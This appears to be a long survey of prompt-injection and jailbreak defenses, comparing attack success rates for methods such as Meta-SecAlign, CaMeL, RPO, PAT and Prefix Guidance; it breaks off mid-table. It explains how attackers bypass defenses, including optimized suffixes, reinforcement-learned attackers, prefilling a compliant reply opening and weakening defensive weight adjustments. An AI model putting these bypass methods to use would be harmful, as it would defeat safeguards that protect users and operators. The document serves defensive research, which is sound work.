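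The Llama columns can be compared directly because the model, scenarios and attacker are the same. Meta-SecAlign's 96% is within the ordinary defenses' range of 61% to 100%. Successful search attacks needed a median of 37 queries against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 14 against plain Llama and between 13 and 22 against six of the seven ordinary defenses.

PIGuard did better on both measures, but with it Llama completed only 31% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 57% with no defense and 73% for Meta-SecAlign. Model Armor is a stronger alternative, since it limited the attacker's success rate to 82% while the agent still completed 51% of its tasks. So the attack-trained defense wasn't the best at stopping attacks, but nothing in the comparison suggests that training on attacks made it unusually weak.

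Nasr and colleagues report that most of the successful attacks on the injection-trained models imitated system-level instructions. This looks like the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found. The attackers did not usually win by turning the defense's mechanism against it.

The study does support a narrower worry about training on a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues compare StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers to early defenses for image classifiers, which learned to resist attacks prepared in advance and then failed against new ones. Training that optimizes fresh attacks as the model learns had a better record. A set of attacks generated by a program can also be too narrow. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports a pilot experiment in which a model was trained on generated attacks that mostly followed two templates.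 After training, the average success rate of five unfamiliar kinds of attack fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one of them rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A filter trained on a narrow set of examples would have the same coverage problem.

### What a fair comparison would need

The 12 defenses can't be ranked by their success rates, because making a model print a phrase is a different task from making an agent send an email. A fair comparison would keep the model, tasks, attacker and budget the same, and include the model with no defense. It would also measure how much ordinary work still gets done, because a filter could stop every attack by blocking everything.

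The closest thing to such a test is the main experiment in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. The researchers ran six adaptive attacks on 40 AgentDojo cases for each of two models. They compared seven existing defenses with their own defense, RETA, which trains a model on varied attacks and teaches it to check each action against the user's task. The table shows the average success rate of the six attacks and the rate for whichever worked best.

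| Defense | Built from an attack? | Qwen3-4B, average | Qwen3-4B, best attack | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 32.1% | 57.5% | 14.2% | 35.0% |
| RETA | Yes | 2.9% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Yes | 12.5% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Data Sentinel | Arguably | 27.9% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | No | 16.3% | 27.5% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
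| MELON | No | 20.8% | 30.0% | 14.6% | 32.5% |
| PromptGuard | No | 27.9% | 57.5% | 13.8% | 25.0% |
| Spotlighting | No | 28.3% | 52.5% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| PIGuard | No | 33.8% | 50.0% | 18.8% | 35.0% |

The two defenses trained on attacks have the lowest average attack success rates on both models. If building a defense from attacks generally made it fragile, we would expect their rates to be higher. Some of the differences are small, given that one case changes the rate for any single attack by 2.5 percentage points. On Llama, the best attack beat Prompt Sandwiching in four cases and Meta-SecAlign in eight, so a determined attacker would have found Prompt Sandwiching's plain repetition harder to get past. RETA's figures also come from the people who designed it.

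A defense that stops most existing attacks can still fail against a stronger attacker. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model on just 100 examples, then tested it against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign on 13 benchmarks covering question answering, retrieved documents and long texts. Hand-written attacks succeeded 4% to 7% of the time, and three search methods averaged between 11% and 21%. The trained model succeeded 87% of the time on a single try and essentially always within ten.

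PISmith was also one of the six attacks in the 40-case experiment, where it beat Meta-SecAlign on Llama 3.1 8B in only one case, or 2.5%. It had a budget of 80 queries per case. The tasks were also harder for the attacker, because the agent had to choose the right tool and fill in the right details. A small model may fail at the attacker's task because it lacks the ability to do agent tasks in general. Yin and colleagues left this version of Meta-SecAlign out of their own AgentDojo tests because it did too poorly at ordinary agent tasks.

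Giving every defense the same attack and the same number of queries doesn't guarantee equal pressure. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training-based defense, ran PISmith's published code in its own tests. In most configurations, the attack never succeeded during training, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not report this as a success for the defense, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness."

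Attacks are also difficult to reproduce. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that few earlier adaptive attacks have code that others can run. The paper compares its own attack with an earlier one on the 80 AgentDojo scenarios that Nasr and colleagues had used. The earlier attack worked in two scenarios, while the new one worked in six with a budget of 25 queries. A developer who tested a defense with the weaker attack could easily mistake the attack's limitations for security.

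RETA held up in its developers' adaptive tests, and two defenses that weren't built from attacks have held up in other adaptive tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine defended systems. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Another defense used ordinary application code to check each reply before the user received it, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks.

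*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which enforces rules on an agent's actions from outside the model's text. Progent reduced the average success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a handwritten adaptive attack had an even lower success rate of 2.6%. This last result is only limited reassurance, because an attacker who adapts can always go back to the standard attack. The lower rate therefore suggests that the adaptive attack wasn't strong.

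These two cases do not show that ordinary defenses are safer than attack-derived ones, because both defenses also differ from a shield prompt in where they act. Neither leaves the final decision to a model that reads the attacker's text. Nasr and colleagues excluded a related group of defenses, which plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted data, because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. To learn whether a defense's origin makes it fragile, researchers would have to compare an attack-derived defense with an ordinary one that acts at the same point in the system.

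## The case that control of the channel decides the outcome

The defenses that held up without relying on the model's judgment suggest that a technique's robustness depends on whether the attacker can write in the same place as the defender, rather than on the technique itself.

When a defender steers a model by adding a refusal direction to its activations, an attacker needs to be able to edit those activations to erase it. An attacker who can only plant a sentence in a hotel review has to search for wording that gets the model to comply despite the added direction, and may not find any.

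Attackers *overwrite* a defense when they remove or replace what the defender contributed. They *work around* it when they leave the contribution in place and still get the result they want. The table applies this distinction to attackers who have only the access named in each row.

| Where the attacker can write | Can overwrite | Can only work around | Cannot touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved data only | Nothing the developer adds | Shield prompts, trained separation of instructions and data, filters, safe reply openings, steering | Rules in ordinary code that choose actions without reading the data |
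| User text | The user's instruction, and so any defense that repeats it or plans from it | System-prompt text, refusal training, filters, safe reply openings, steering | Limits in code that apply to every user |
| Start of the reply | The developer's own safe opening | Defensive text, refusal training, filters, steering | Limits in code on what the system can do |
| Activations | Steering vectors, and detectors that read the same activations | Defensive text, refusal training, safe reply openings, filters on the output | Limits in code on what the system can do |
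| Weights | Any behavior the model learned in training | Defensive text, safe reply openings, steering, filters on the output | Limits in code that someone else runs |

These entries follow from how the techniques work, but they don't show how hard it is to work around a defense. Attackers beat Prompt Sandwiching nearly every time even though they couldn't write after the repeated instruction. So the view supports firm predictions about overwriting and about defenses the attacker can't alter, but much weaker ones about the cases in between.

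### Boundaries that a model learns

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) compare prompt injection to an old payphone fraud. To signal that a caller had hung up, a payphone sent a 2600 Hz tone down the same line that carried the caller's voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to make that tone, so callers could fake the signal and phone for free. The lasting fix was to separate the signals from the voice, so that no sound a caller made could imitate a signal.

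StruQ tries to give language models a similar separation. Ordinary software puts reserved tokens around the instruction and the data, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. The researchers then fine-tune the model on a set of tasks. They leave about half of the tasks unchanged, and in most of the others they hide a second instruction in the data, sometimes after a fake completion. The target answer always responds only to the real instruction.

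Only the deletion of delimiters from the data is an enforced boundary. The delimiter tokens have no effect unless the model has learned to ignore instructions in the data. In *StruQ*'s tests on Llama 7B, the success rate of fake completions that used the real delimiters fell from 96% to 0%, and near-copies of the delimiters worked at most 1% of the time. Suffixes optimized with gradients still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%.

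Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, also put untrusted data in a separate role, but they train the model on pairs of answers. Suppose the user asks for a recipe and the data reads "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" The preferred answer, y₊, gives a recipe, and the rejected answer, y₋, discusses yoga. For an input x, training minimizes

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)) − log(π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)) ] )

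Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely and the yoga answer less likely, both relative to the original model.

Models don't always learn the boundary researchers intend. An earlier method, SecAlign, always put the injected instruction at the end of the data. Training of this kind taught Llama 3.3 70B to ignore the last instruction, even when it came from the user. When a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty reply. It completed only 15.5% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84.5% when the researchers put about half of the injections at the beginning.

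A learned boundary may also hold in one setting and fail in another. In the same study, GPT-5 followed injections in 0.2% of AgentDojo cases but in 52.6% of cases on SEP, a benchmark of instruction-following tasks. The researchers placed the injections in tool output, which OpenAI trains its models to trust less.

StruQ and Meta-SecAlign both failed almost completely against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues. The attackers found text that the models obeyed when it was placed in the data, so they didn't need to forge a reserved token. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* offers an explanation in part of its proof. There are unlimited ways to word the same instruction, and a finite set of training examples can't guarantee that a model will treat them all alike.

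Someone who has the model's weights doesn't need to find wording that gets past the defense. Meta-SecAlign stores its defensive training as an adjustment to the original weights, and a single number sets the adjustment's strength. Lowering that number moves the model back toward its undefended state without further training.

### Boundaries that software enforces

The alternative is to have ordinary software control what the system may do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, an agent design that splits work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a channel's messages and tell him about a meeting. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to read the messages, extract the address and send the note. A second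 model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns the address. Ordinary code runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it.

A malicious message can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never reads the messages. But the message can still make the second model return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore checks the labels against a set of policies before each tool call. A policy could forbid sending mail to an address from an untrusted source, but it would also block the user's legitimate request to write to Bob.

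CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't introduce new actions. The data can still influence which of the planned actions happens, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* If the program sends a form to one office when it is marked urgent and to another otherwise, whoever fills in the form chooses the office. They also discuss a flaw that other researchers found in CaMeL's code, which can label a value as trusted even though the value depends on an untrusted condition.

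CaMeL doesn't inspect the final answer either. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) point out that a summary could repeat a planted instruction to a person who then follows it. They work for a company that sells AI security, but the gap follows from CaMeL's design.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defenses with an attack that revises each injection over six rounds, using only its success rate as feedback. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall. DRIFT, which restricts an agent's actions but also uses a model to judge suspicious instructions, also did well, although revising the injections raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 2.6% to 6.4%. The attack generally worked better against defenses that restrict actions when part of the decision depended on a model.

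CaMeL's protection makes agents less useful and uses more tokens. On four of the five models in that study, it reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed more than any other defense. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, measured a 0% attack success rate for CaMeL, but usefulness dropped by about 20% and token use rose to roughly five times as much. Peters-Gill and colleagues found an average loss of 21.6 percentage points on a set of industrial maintenance tasks, and 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the model had to write the program before seeing the data. If an agent reads a file and discovers it needs another one, it can't fetch it unless the program allowed for that.

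An earlier study tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, and found that no attacks succeeded but that CaMeL completed no ordinary tasks either.

### How data gets into a trusted channel

Even an enforced boundary protects only the channel it surrounds. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. One agent fetched the applications from a database. The coordinating agent had them summarized and put the summary into a message telling a third agent what to send. The message also contained an instruction that had been hidden in the database. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

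No agent broke its own rules. The hidden instruction was harmless while it stayed in a data channel, and it took effect when another agent received it as an instruction. The fix gave the agents separate channels for instructions and data, with code that keeps anything from a tool out of the instructions. On a benchmark of 949 attacks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0% with the separate channels. These were fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no added defense, so the demonstration with the job applications is stronger evidence than the averages.

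Users can also open the channel themselves. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list that an attacker can edit, the attacker only has to add an item. He, Zhu and colleagues say their defense isn't meant to stop such cases, because the user has authorized the agent to follow the list. In a milder case from *AutoDojo*, a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the bill gives the attacker's account as the new payment address. The text contains no sentence that reads like a command, and the PIGuard filter let it through.

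### A proof about actions and a measurement of text

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, separates what software can prove from what it can only measure. His system ranks inputs by where they came from: the operator's instruction is highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. Anything made from several inputs takes the lowest of their ranks:

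rank(x₁, …, xₙ) = min(rank(x₁), …, rank(xₙ))

A program outside the model takes the task from the highest-ranked instruction. It allows an action only if even the lowest-ranked input that controls the action ranks high enough. Because there are few ranks, Shkolnikov could check all 8,729 combinations up to a certain size, and found none in which a low-ranked input changed the task or authorized an action. Adding inputs can never raise the lowest rank, so the result holds for any number of inputs.

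The proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Even a supplier who had trained the model to cooperate with attackers couldn't use it to authorize an action, as long as the operator labels the inputs correctly and nobody tampers with the program. But low-ranked text may still supply information used in an authorized action, so the rules would presumably allow a payment the user requested to go to an account number planted by an attacker.

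The proof also doesn't cover what the model writes. To protect that text, the system has the model rewrite low-ranked inputs to remove any commands, then labels each input with its rank. On Gemma 4 26B, this raised the share of injections resisted from 27% to 94%, while the quality of ordinary answers fell from 77% to 73%. Against adaptive attackers, the system resisted 87%, though the test had only 30 scenarios for each type of attacker. In one failure, the model wrote a haiku about two characters instead of summarizing their relationship. The haiku does little harm, but a false medical answer could reach a reader in the same way.

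### When the user is the attacker

Someone who favors attack-derived techniques could reply that all this helps with prompt injection but does little about jailbreaks. Meta-SecAlign and CaMeL treat the user's request as trusted, so they protect the attacker's instruction when the user is the attacker. StruQ treats the developer's instruction as trusted and can treat user input as data. That suits an application with a fixed task, but not a general chatbot, which has to follow its users' requests.

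Shkolnikov's system also ranks users below the operator, but if the operator's instruction is to answer whatever people ask, a harmful question falls within the task. The harm in a jailbreak is usually the reply itself, which leaves no separate action for software to block. Code can still limit what a user gets the system to do, for example by never giving a chatbot access to other customers' records. It can't easily separate dangerous explanations from harmless ones, and a filter for that purpose relies on a learned boundary again.

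People who use a chatbot through a company's website normally can't write in its system prompt or activations, and many services don't let them write the start of the reply. They can't overwrite a defense placed where they can't write, but they can still try to work around it with the text they type. Someone who downloads the model and runs it themselves can also overwrite the defense, because they control the prompt, the reply, the activations and any filter.

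## Optimized defensive text in a prompt the attacker also writes

People write shield prompts by hand. Other researchers have generated defensive text with the same kind of gradient search that produces adversarial suffixes, but optimized it for refusal. An attacker who also writes in the prompt can then run that kind of search against the finished defensive text.

### How RPO finds its string

Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) adds a 20-token string after the user's message. Zhou, Li and Wang designed it to defend against an attacker who can try jailbreaks until one works (*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, 2024).

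Write q for a harmful request, a(q) for the same request after applying jailbreak a, and d for the defensive string. As before, y* is an opening that agrees to help, and y′ is a refusal. For a given d, the attacker's best jailbreak is

a* = argmin over a of −log p(y* | a(q) ⊕ d)

The defender looks for the string that makes a refusal most likely under that jailbreak:

minimize over d: −log p(y′ | a*(q) ⊕ d)

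Zhou and colleagues call this a minimax objective because the defender prepares for the worst attack, though strictly speaking both sides minimize, with opposite replies as their targets. Since a* depends on d, improving the string can change which jailbreak is worst, so the program has to alternate between choosing attacks and updating the string.

The program uses 25 harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak: adversarial suffixes, handwritten prompts, and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites a jailbreak in ordinary language based on the target's replies. If, for one request, these give the agreeing opening probabilities of 2%, 5% and 30%, the program keeps the PAIR version and spends the next 50 rounds swapping tokens in d to make a refusal more likely. It then generates new suffixes and PAIR prompts against the improved string and chooses again. The process ends after 500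 rounds, when the string has been optimized against about ten sets of attacks.

The objective measures only how the reply begins. If the refusal has a probability of 90%, the agreeing opening can't have more than 10%. But a harmful reply could begin some other way, for example with the first line of a story, and the program would barely register a jailbreak that produced one.

### The original results

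Zhou and colleagues ran the search on Llama 2 7B and then added the string it found to other models' prompts. Their best-known results come from JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. PAIR's success rate fell from 50% to 6% on GPT-4 and from 4% to 0% on Llama 2 7B. The drop on Llama 2 is small because PAIR had worked on only four requests to begin with. The drop on GPT-4 is large, but putting a few examples in the prompt as a defense also cut the rate to 10%.

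RPO did much worse on Vicuna 13B, an older model without safety training. Handwritten jailbreaks still succeeded 70% of the time, down from 79%, even though RPO had been optimized against them. Rephrasing the user's message cut the rate to 15%.

The string also helped much less on HarmBench, which covers more kinds of request, including ones that involve copyright. Here are the success rates of six attacks on two commercial models:

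| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with RPO | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes | 42.6% | 9.3% | 22.3% | 9.0% |
| AutoDAN (optimized prompts) | 6.5% | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| PAIR | 36.3% | 29.4% | 33.8% | 31.2% |
| TAP (branching rewrites) | 38.9% | 33.0% | 37.6% | 35.8% |
| Few-shot examples | 27.6% | 25.9% | 9.3% | 7.0% |
| PAP (persuasive wording) | 11.3% | 10.0% | 11.6% | 10.9% |
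| Average | 27.2% | 18.5% | 19.2% | 15.7% |

PAIR's success on GPT-4 fell by 44 percentage points on JailbreakBench but by less than 3 here. The two tests use different requests and judge replies differently, but the gap is so large that the 6% can't be taken as a measure of GPT-4's resistance to PAIR in general.

On both models, nearly two thirds of the total improvement is against adversarial suffixes. Repeating the user's instruction also stops many suffixes, so some of RPO's benefit may not have required optimization.

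Zhou and colleagues also offer a proof about attacks that RPO wasn't optimized against. But the proof compares the undefended model under a new attack with the defended model under the old ones, so it can't show how well the defended model would resist the new attack.

### Attacks on the finished string

Zhou and colleagues did test an attacker who knows the string. They let PAIR revise its prompts against it and ran suffix optimization for 500 rounds with the string in place, the kind of test missing from the shield-prompt study. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate rose only from 16% to 20%, and the suffix attack's from 0% to 1%. Neither attack succeeded on Llama 2.

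Nasr and colleagues later broke RPO 96% of the time with suffix optimization and 98% of the time with reinforcement learning. Even if every attack would have succeeded without RPO, it stopped only 4% of the first kind and 2% of the second.

RPO failed against a kind of attack that it had been fitted to. Its training set included adversarial suffixes, which produced the 96%, as well as natural-language attacks from PAIR and handwritten jailbreaks. One of the successful reinforcement-learning attacks does look unfamiliar, since it presents the request as material for a spy thriller, but a lack of natural-language attacks in the training set doesn't explain the failure.

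The effort each side spends is a better explanation. During training, the program refreshed its attacks about ten times and stopped each one after a limited number of steps. A later attacker can spend a whole search on a single request while the defensive string stays the same.

The original adaptive test also used a weak attack on Llama 2. With no defense, suffixes succeeded against that model only 2% of the time on JailbreakBench, compared with 31.9% on HarmBench.

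The Vicuna result is harder to explain. On that model, the suffixes worked on 58% of requests without RPO and on 1% when optimized against it. The two studies used different requests, which may account for part of the gap. The suffix optimization may also have worked poorly, since Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks unreliable and say they need extensive tuning.

### PAT and the price of refusing

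Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) puts its string before the user's message instead of after it. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, search for a 15-token defensive prefix d and a 20-token attack suffix s at the same time. In each of 100 rounds, the program first improves the attack:

minimize over s: −log p(y* | d ⊕ q ⊕ s)

It then improves the defense:

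minimize over d: α × [−log p(g | d ⊕ b)] + (1 − α) × [−log p(y′ | d ⊕ q ⊕ s)]

Here b is an ordinary question, g is a good answer to it, and α sets how much ordinary questions count. If α were zero, a prefix that made the model refuse everything would score very well. RPO's objective has no term for ordinary questions. Mo and colleagues took their ordinary questions from Bing searches and found that a smaller α gave more protection but made the model less useful.

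PAT had mixed effects on ordinary conversation. On MT-Bench, which scores replies out of ten, Vicuna 7B's score rose from 6.55 to 6.68, while GPT-4's fell from 9.32 to 8.77. RPO lowered GPT-4's score less, by 0.12 points, but lowered Vicuna 13B's by 0.61.

PAT worked against other jailbreaks in the first tests, though Zhou and colleagues had suspected it would transfer poorly because it trains against only one kind. Across five attacks on Vicuna 7B, it reduced the average success rate from 70.8% to 1.8%, and PAIR succeeded only 1% of the time.

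In those tests, the attacker didn't know the prefix. Mo and colleagues consider protection against a fully informed attacker an ideal rather than a practical goal, but they also tested an attacker who had obtained both the model's parameters and the details of the defense.

| Attack | Vicuna 7B, no defense | PAT, unknown to attacker | PAT, known to attacker | Llama 2 7B, no defense | PAT, unknown to attacker | PAT, known to attacker |
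|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes | 92% | 1% | 23% | 36% | 0% | 12% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% | 20% | 2% | 9% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% | 60% | 1% | 15% |
| TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% | 47% | 1% | 13% |

The informed attacker did much better, but still far worse than against the undefended models. So PAT made these attacks harder, at least at the budgets Mo and colleagues used.

Someone who could try all four attacks on Vicuna, though, would succeed on between 37% and 99% of requests, depending on how often the attacks succeeded on the same requests. RPO's record is another reason for caution, since it also did well in its developers' own adaptive test.

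Mo and colleagues compared PAT's optimized prefix with a plain-English reminder to behave responsibly. On Llama 2 7B, the reminder cut the average attack success rate from 32.6% to 1.4%, almost as low as PAT's 0.8%. On Vicuna 7B, which resisted attacks less to begin with, the reminder had no effect and PAT did far better. The attacker in these tests was uninformed, so the results don't show which kind of text would better withstand someone optimizing against it.

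### Defensive suffixes from small models

A gradient search on a large model is expensive, so Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in LLMs through Defensive Suffix Generation*, ran theirs on models with 270 million and about 1 billion parameters. They then added the resulting suffixes to the prompts of four larger models. Their loss combines two parts:

L = L_def − α log(L_adv)

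L_def falls as a safe reply becomes more likely, and L_adv rises as a harmful reply becomes less likely, so lowering L promotes both changes.

The suffix reportedly lowered success rates by 11% on average. However, it was tested on plain harmful requests with no jailbreak added, so the result doesn't show whether it withstands any attacker, adaptive or otherwise. The scoring is also uncertain because the two judge models disagreed by more than the reported improvement. With no suffix, GPT-3.5 judged 53% of Llama 2 7B's replies harmful, while GPT-4 judged only 16% harmful.

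### A guard that writes new text each time

A developer could also avoid giving the attacker a fixed string. In *EvoDefense*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) use a second model, the guard, to write a new defensive prompt for each suspicious request. A small classifier first decides whether the request is safe. If it isn't, the guard writes a summary of the task, a list of the risky parts, and instructions on what to refuse. The chatbot is supposed to be able to answer from this text alone, without seeing the attacker's wording.

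Another model then scores the reply for safety. If the score is too low, the guard tries again with the failed attempt as context. On Qwen 7B, a second round reduced PAIR's success rate from 8.1% to 2.8%, but further rounds made little consistent difference.

Li and colleagues trained the guard on pairs of better and worse defensive prompts and then froze its weights, so it doesn't learn from attackers after deployment. The system can still revise its text several times for one request.

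EvoDefense did well on fairly recent models against attacks prepared for undefended ones. The success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attacker that builds its own collection of jailbreak strategies, fell from 29.4% to 8.4% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 10.0% to 0.9% on GPT-5.

Li and colleagues also let AutoDAN-Turbo adapt to the defended system for up to 20 attempts per request. The attack succeeded 5.6% to 11.3% of the time on four open models, compared with 30.5% to 45.3% with no defense.

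But part of the guard's training data came from AutoDAN-Turbo, which gave the guard an advantage it wouldn't have against an unfamiliar attacker. Successful attacks needed an average of 15 to 17 attempts, up from 6 to 9 without the defense. Because the limit was 20 attempts, many of the failed attacks might have succeeded with more.

An attacker who knew the design would probably target the classifier, because any request it labels safe reaches the chatbot with no defensive text. Constantly changing the text makes it harder to optimize against, but doesn't protect the classifier.

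### The precedent in image classification

Researchers who work on image classifiers had already tried turning an attack around at the moment of use. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels very slightly. Given an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a small change δ that maximizes the classifier's loss, L(f(x + δ), y). Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, add a change in the opposite direction before classifying the image:

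γ = argmin over ζ of L(f(x + ζ), ŷ)

The defender doesn't know the correct label, so ŷ is the classifier's first guess. The defense changes the image to raise the classifier's confidence in that guess, then classifies the changed image, x + γ.

This seemed to work well. Under a standard set of attacks on small photographs, it raised the accuracy of one of the best available classifiers from 60.53% to 79.21%. But raising confidence in a guess doesn't change the guess, so if an attacker has already made the classifier mistake a cat for a dog, the defense makes "dog" more certain. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledged that any image that fools the original classifier also fools the defended one, though they considered an attacker with full knowledge of the defense the least realistic case.

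Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined this defense and eight others in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. By "adaptive" they mean that a defense runs a new computation for each image, not that it responds to attackers. They attacked the anti-adversary defense with a method that uses only the classifier's final label, not its confidence. The classifier was right 66.6% of the time both with and without the defense. The defense had seemed to help because it made the classifier so confident everywhere that attackers relying on its scores couldn't tell which changes helped.

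HD, another of the nine, borrows from attackers even more directly. It runs the same kind of search an attacker would, altering each incoming image to weaken the evidence for every label at once, in the hope that the evidence for wrong labels will weaken sooner than the evidence for the right one. Its developers reported 65.7% accuracy under attack. Croce and colleagues measured 61.0%, compared with 63.0% for the same classifier without HD.

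None of the nine defenses improved an already robust classifier, and four made one worse. The best result on a weaker classifier was an increase from 0% to 33.7%, with 176 times the usual computation. Croce and colleagues suggest that the extra computation could become an advantage if attackers needed even more. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) applies this idea in a later defense of the same kind. RPO and PAT can't benefit from it, because a few fixed tokens add very little computation to an attacker's search.

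The comparison with RPO is also imperfect because the anti-adversary defense pushes toward whatever the classifier was going to answer, whereas RPO always pushes toward refusal. RPO can therefore stop a jailbreak that would otherwise have worked, and it often did so against attackers who weren't expecting it.

### Whether attackers undo the string or get around it

Croce and colleagues worked around a defense without overwriting it. The defense adds corrections to a classifier's internal activations. The classifier can still be wrong with the corrections in place, although the defense's developers had argued that adaptive attacks were infeasible because an attacker would have to drive the corrections to zero. When Croce and colleagues optimized an attack that took the corrections into account, accuracy fell from 34.5% to 5.6%.

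The same reasoning applies to RPO, and most of the evidence suggests that attackers got around its string. The spy-thriller prompt contains nothing directed at the string, and Nasr and colleagues saw no difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without RPO. Zhou and colleagues' own account of RPO also supports this. They found that a defensive string took about an eighth as much computation to find as an adversarial suffix, and they concluded that it strengthens the model's existing tendency to refuse. If so, the string helps less when a story makes a request look acceptable, because the model is then less inclined to refuse.

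Adversarial suffixes are a less clear case, because the search fits them to the defensive string. Against PAT, they succeeded 1% of the time when the attacker didn't know the prefix and 23% when the attacker did. The new suffixes may counteract the prefix, or the increase may only mean that a suffix has to fit whatever text surrounds it. The same thing happens when a developer repeats the user's instruction, a defense not derived from an attack.

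Researchers could separate these explanations by removing the defensive string and rerunning the suffixes that beat the defended model. Suffixes that still worked would be overcoming refusal in general, while those that stopped working would depend on the string in some way. Even that dependence wouldn't show that the string inherited its fragility from the attack method, unless a plain reminder of the same length resisted the same search better. Without that comparison, RPO's failure is stronger evidence against relying on fixed defensive text than against using an attacker's method to find it.

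## Setting the first words of the model's reply

RPO and PAT add their defensive text to the prompt, where the attacker also writes. Prefilling instead lets a developer begin the model's reply with a refusal, and many services don't let users write in the reply.

### Why the opening matters so much

The probability of a whole reply is a product with one factor per token:

P(y₁…yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

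The probability of each word in a reply depends on the words before it. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of opening its reply to a harmful request with "Sure", and always gives a harmful answer after that opening. The model looks safe because the probability of a harmful answer is only 0.001. But anyone who can start the model's reply with "Sure" raises that probability to 1.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training had left some models close to this state. They compared how the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B and the base versions, which had no safety training, predicted each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed most for the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues think this happens because people who write training examples don't naturally start a harmful answer and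 then refuse. Training that scores the model's own replies has a similar gap, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to penalize.

Opening a model's reply with a refusal greatly reduces harmful replies, even without safety training. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of harmful requests, but only 2.1% when its reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary writing, an apology like this usually leads to a refusal, and the models had learned to continue the pattern.

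### Prefix Guidance

A developer can't open every reply with a refusal, because the model would then turn down ordinary requests too. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prefix Guidance*, avoid this by using the forced refusal as a test:

1. The software opens the reply with a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot".
2. The model continues for 50 tokens, which usually supply a reason for refusing.
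3. A small classifier decides whether the reason concerns harm.
4. If it does, the model finishes the refusal. If it doesn't, the software discards the text and has the model answer the original request from the beginning.

The test works because the excuse a model gives after a forced refusal depends on the request. Vicuna called a harmful request unethical and illegal, but after a request about fitness topics, it apologized that its list of topics was incomplete. Zhao and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,550 examples of each kind of excuse. They also chose a separate opening for each model, which for Llama 2 was just the word "I".

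They tested the method on 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco, using 50 harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak. One, DeepInception, puts the request inside nested fictional stories. Another, ReNeLLM, rewrites the request and hides it in a task such as completing code.

| Attack | Vicuna, no defense | Vicuna, Prefix Guidance | Llama 2, no defense | Llama 2, Prefix Guidance |
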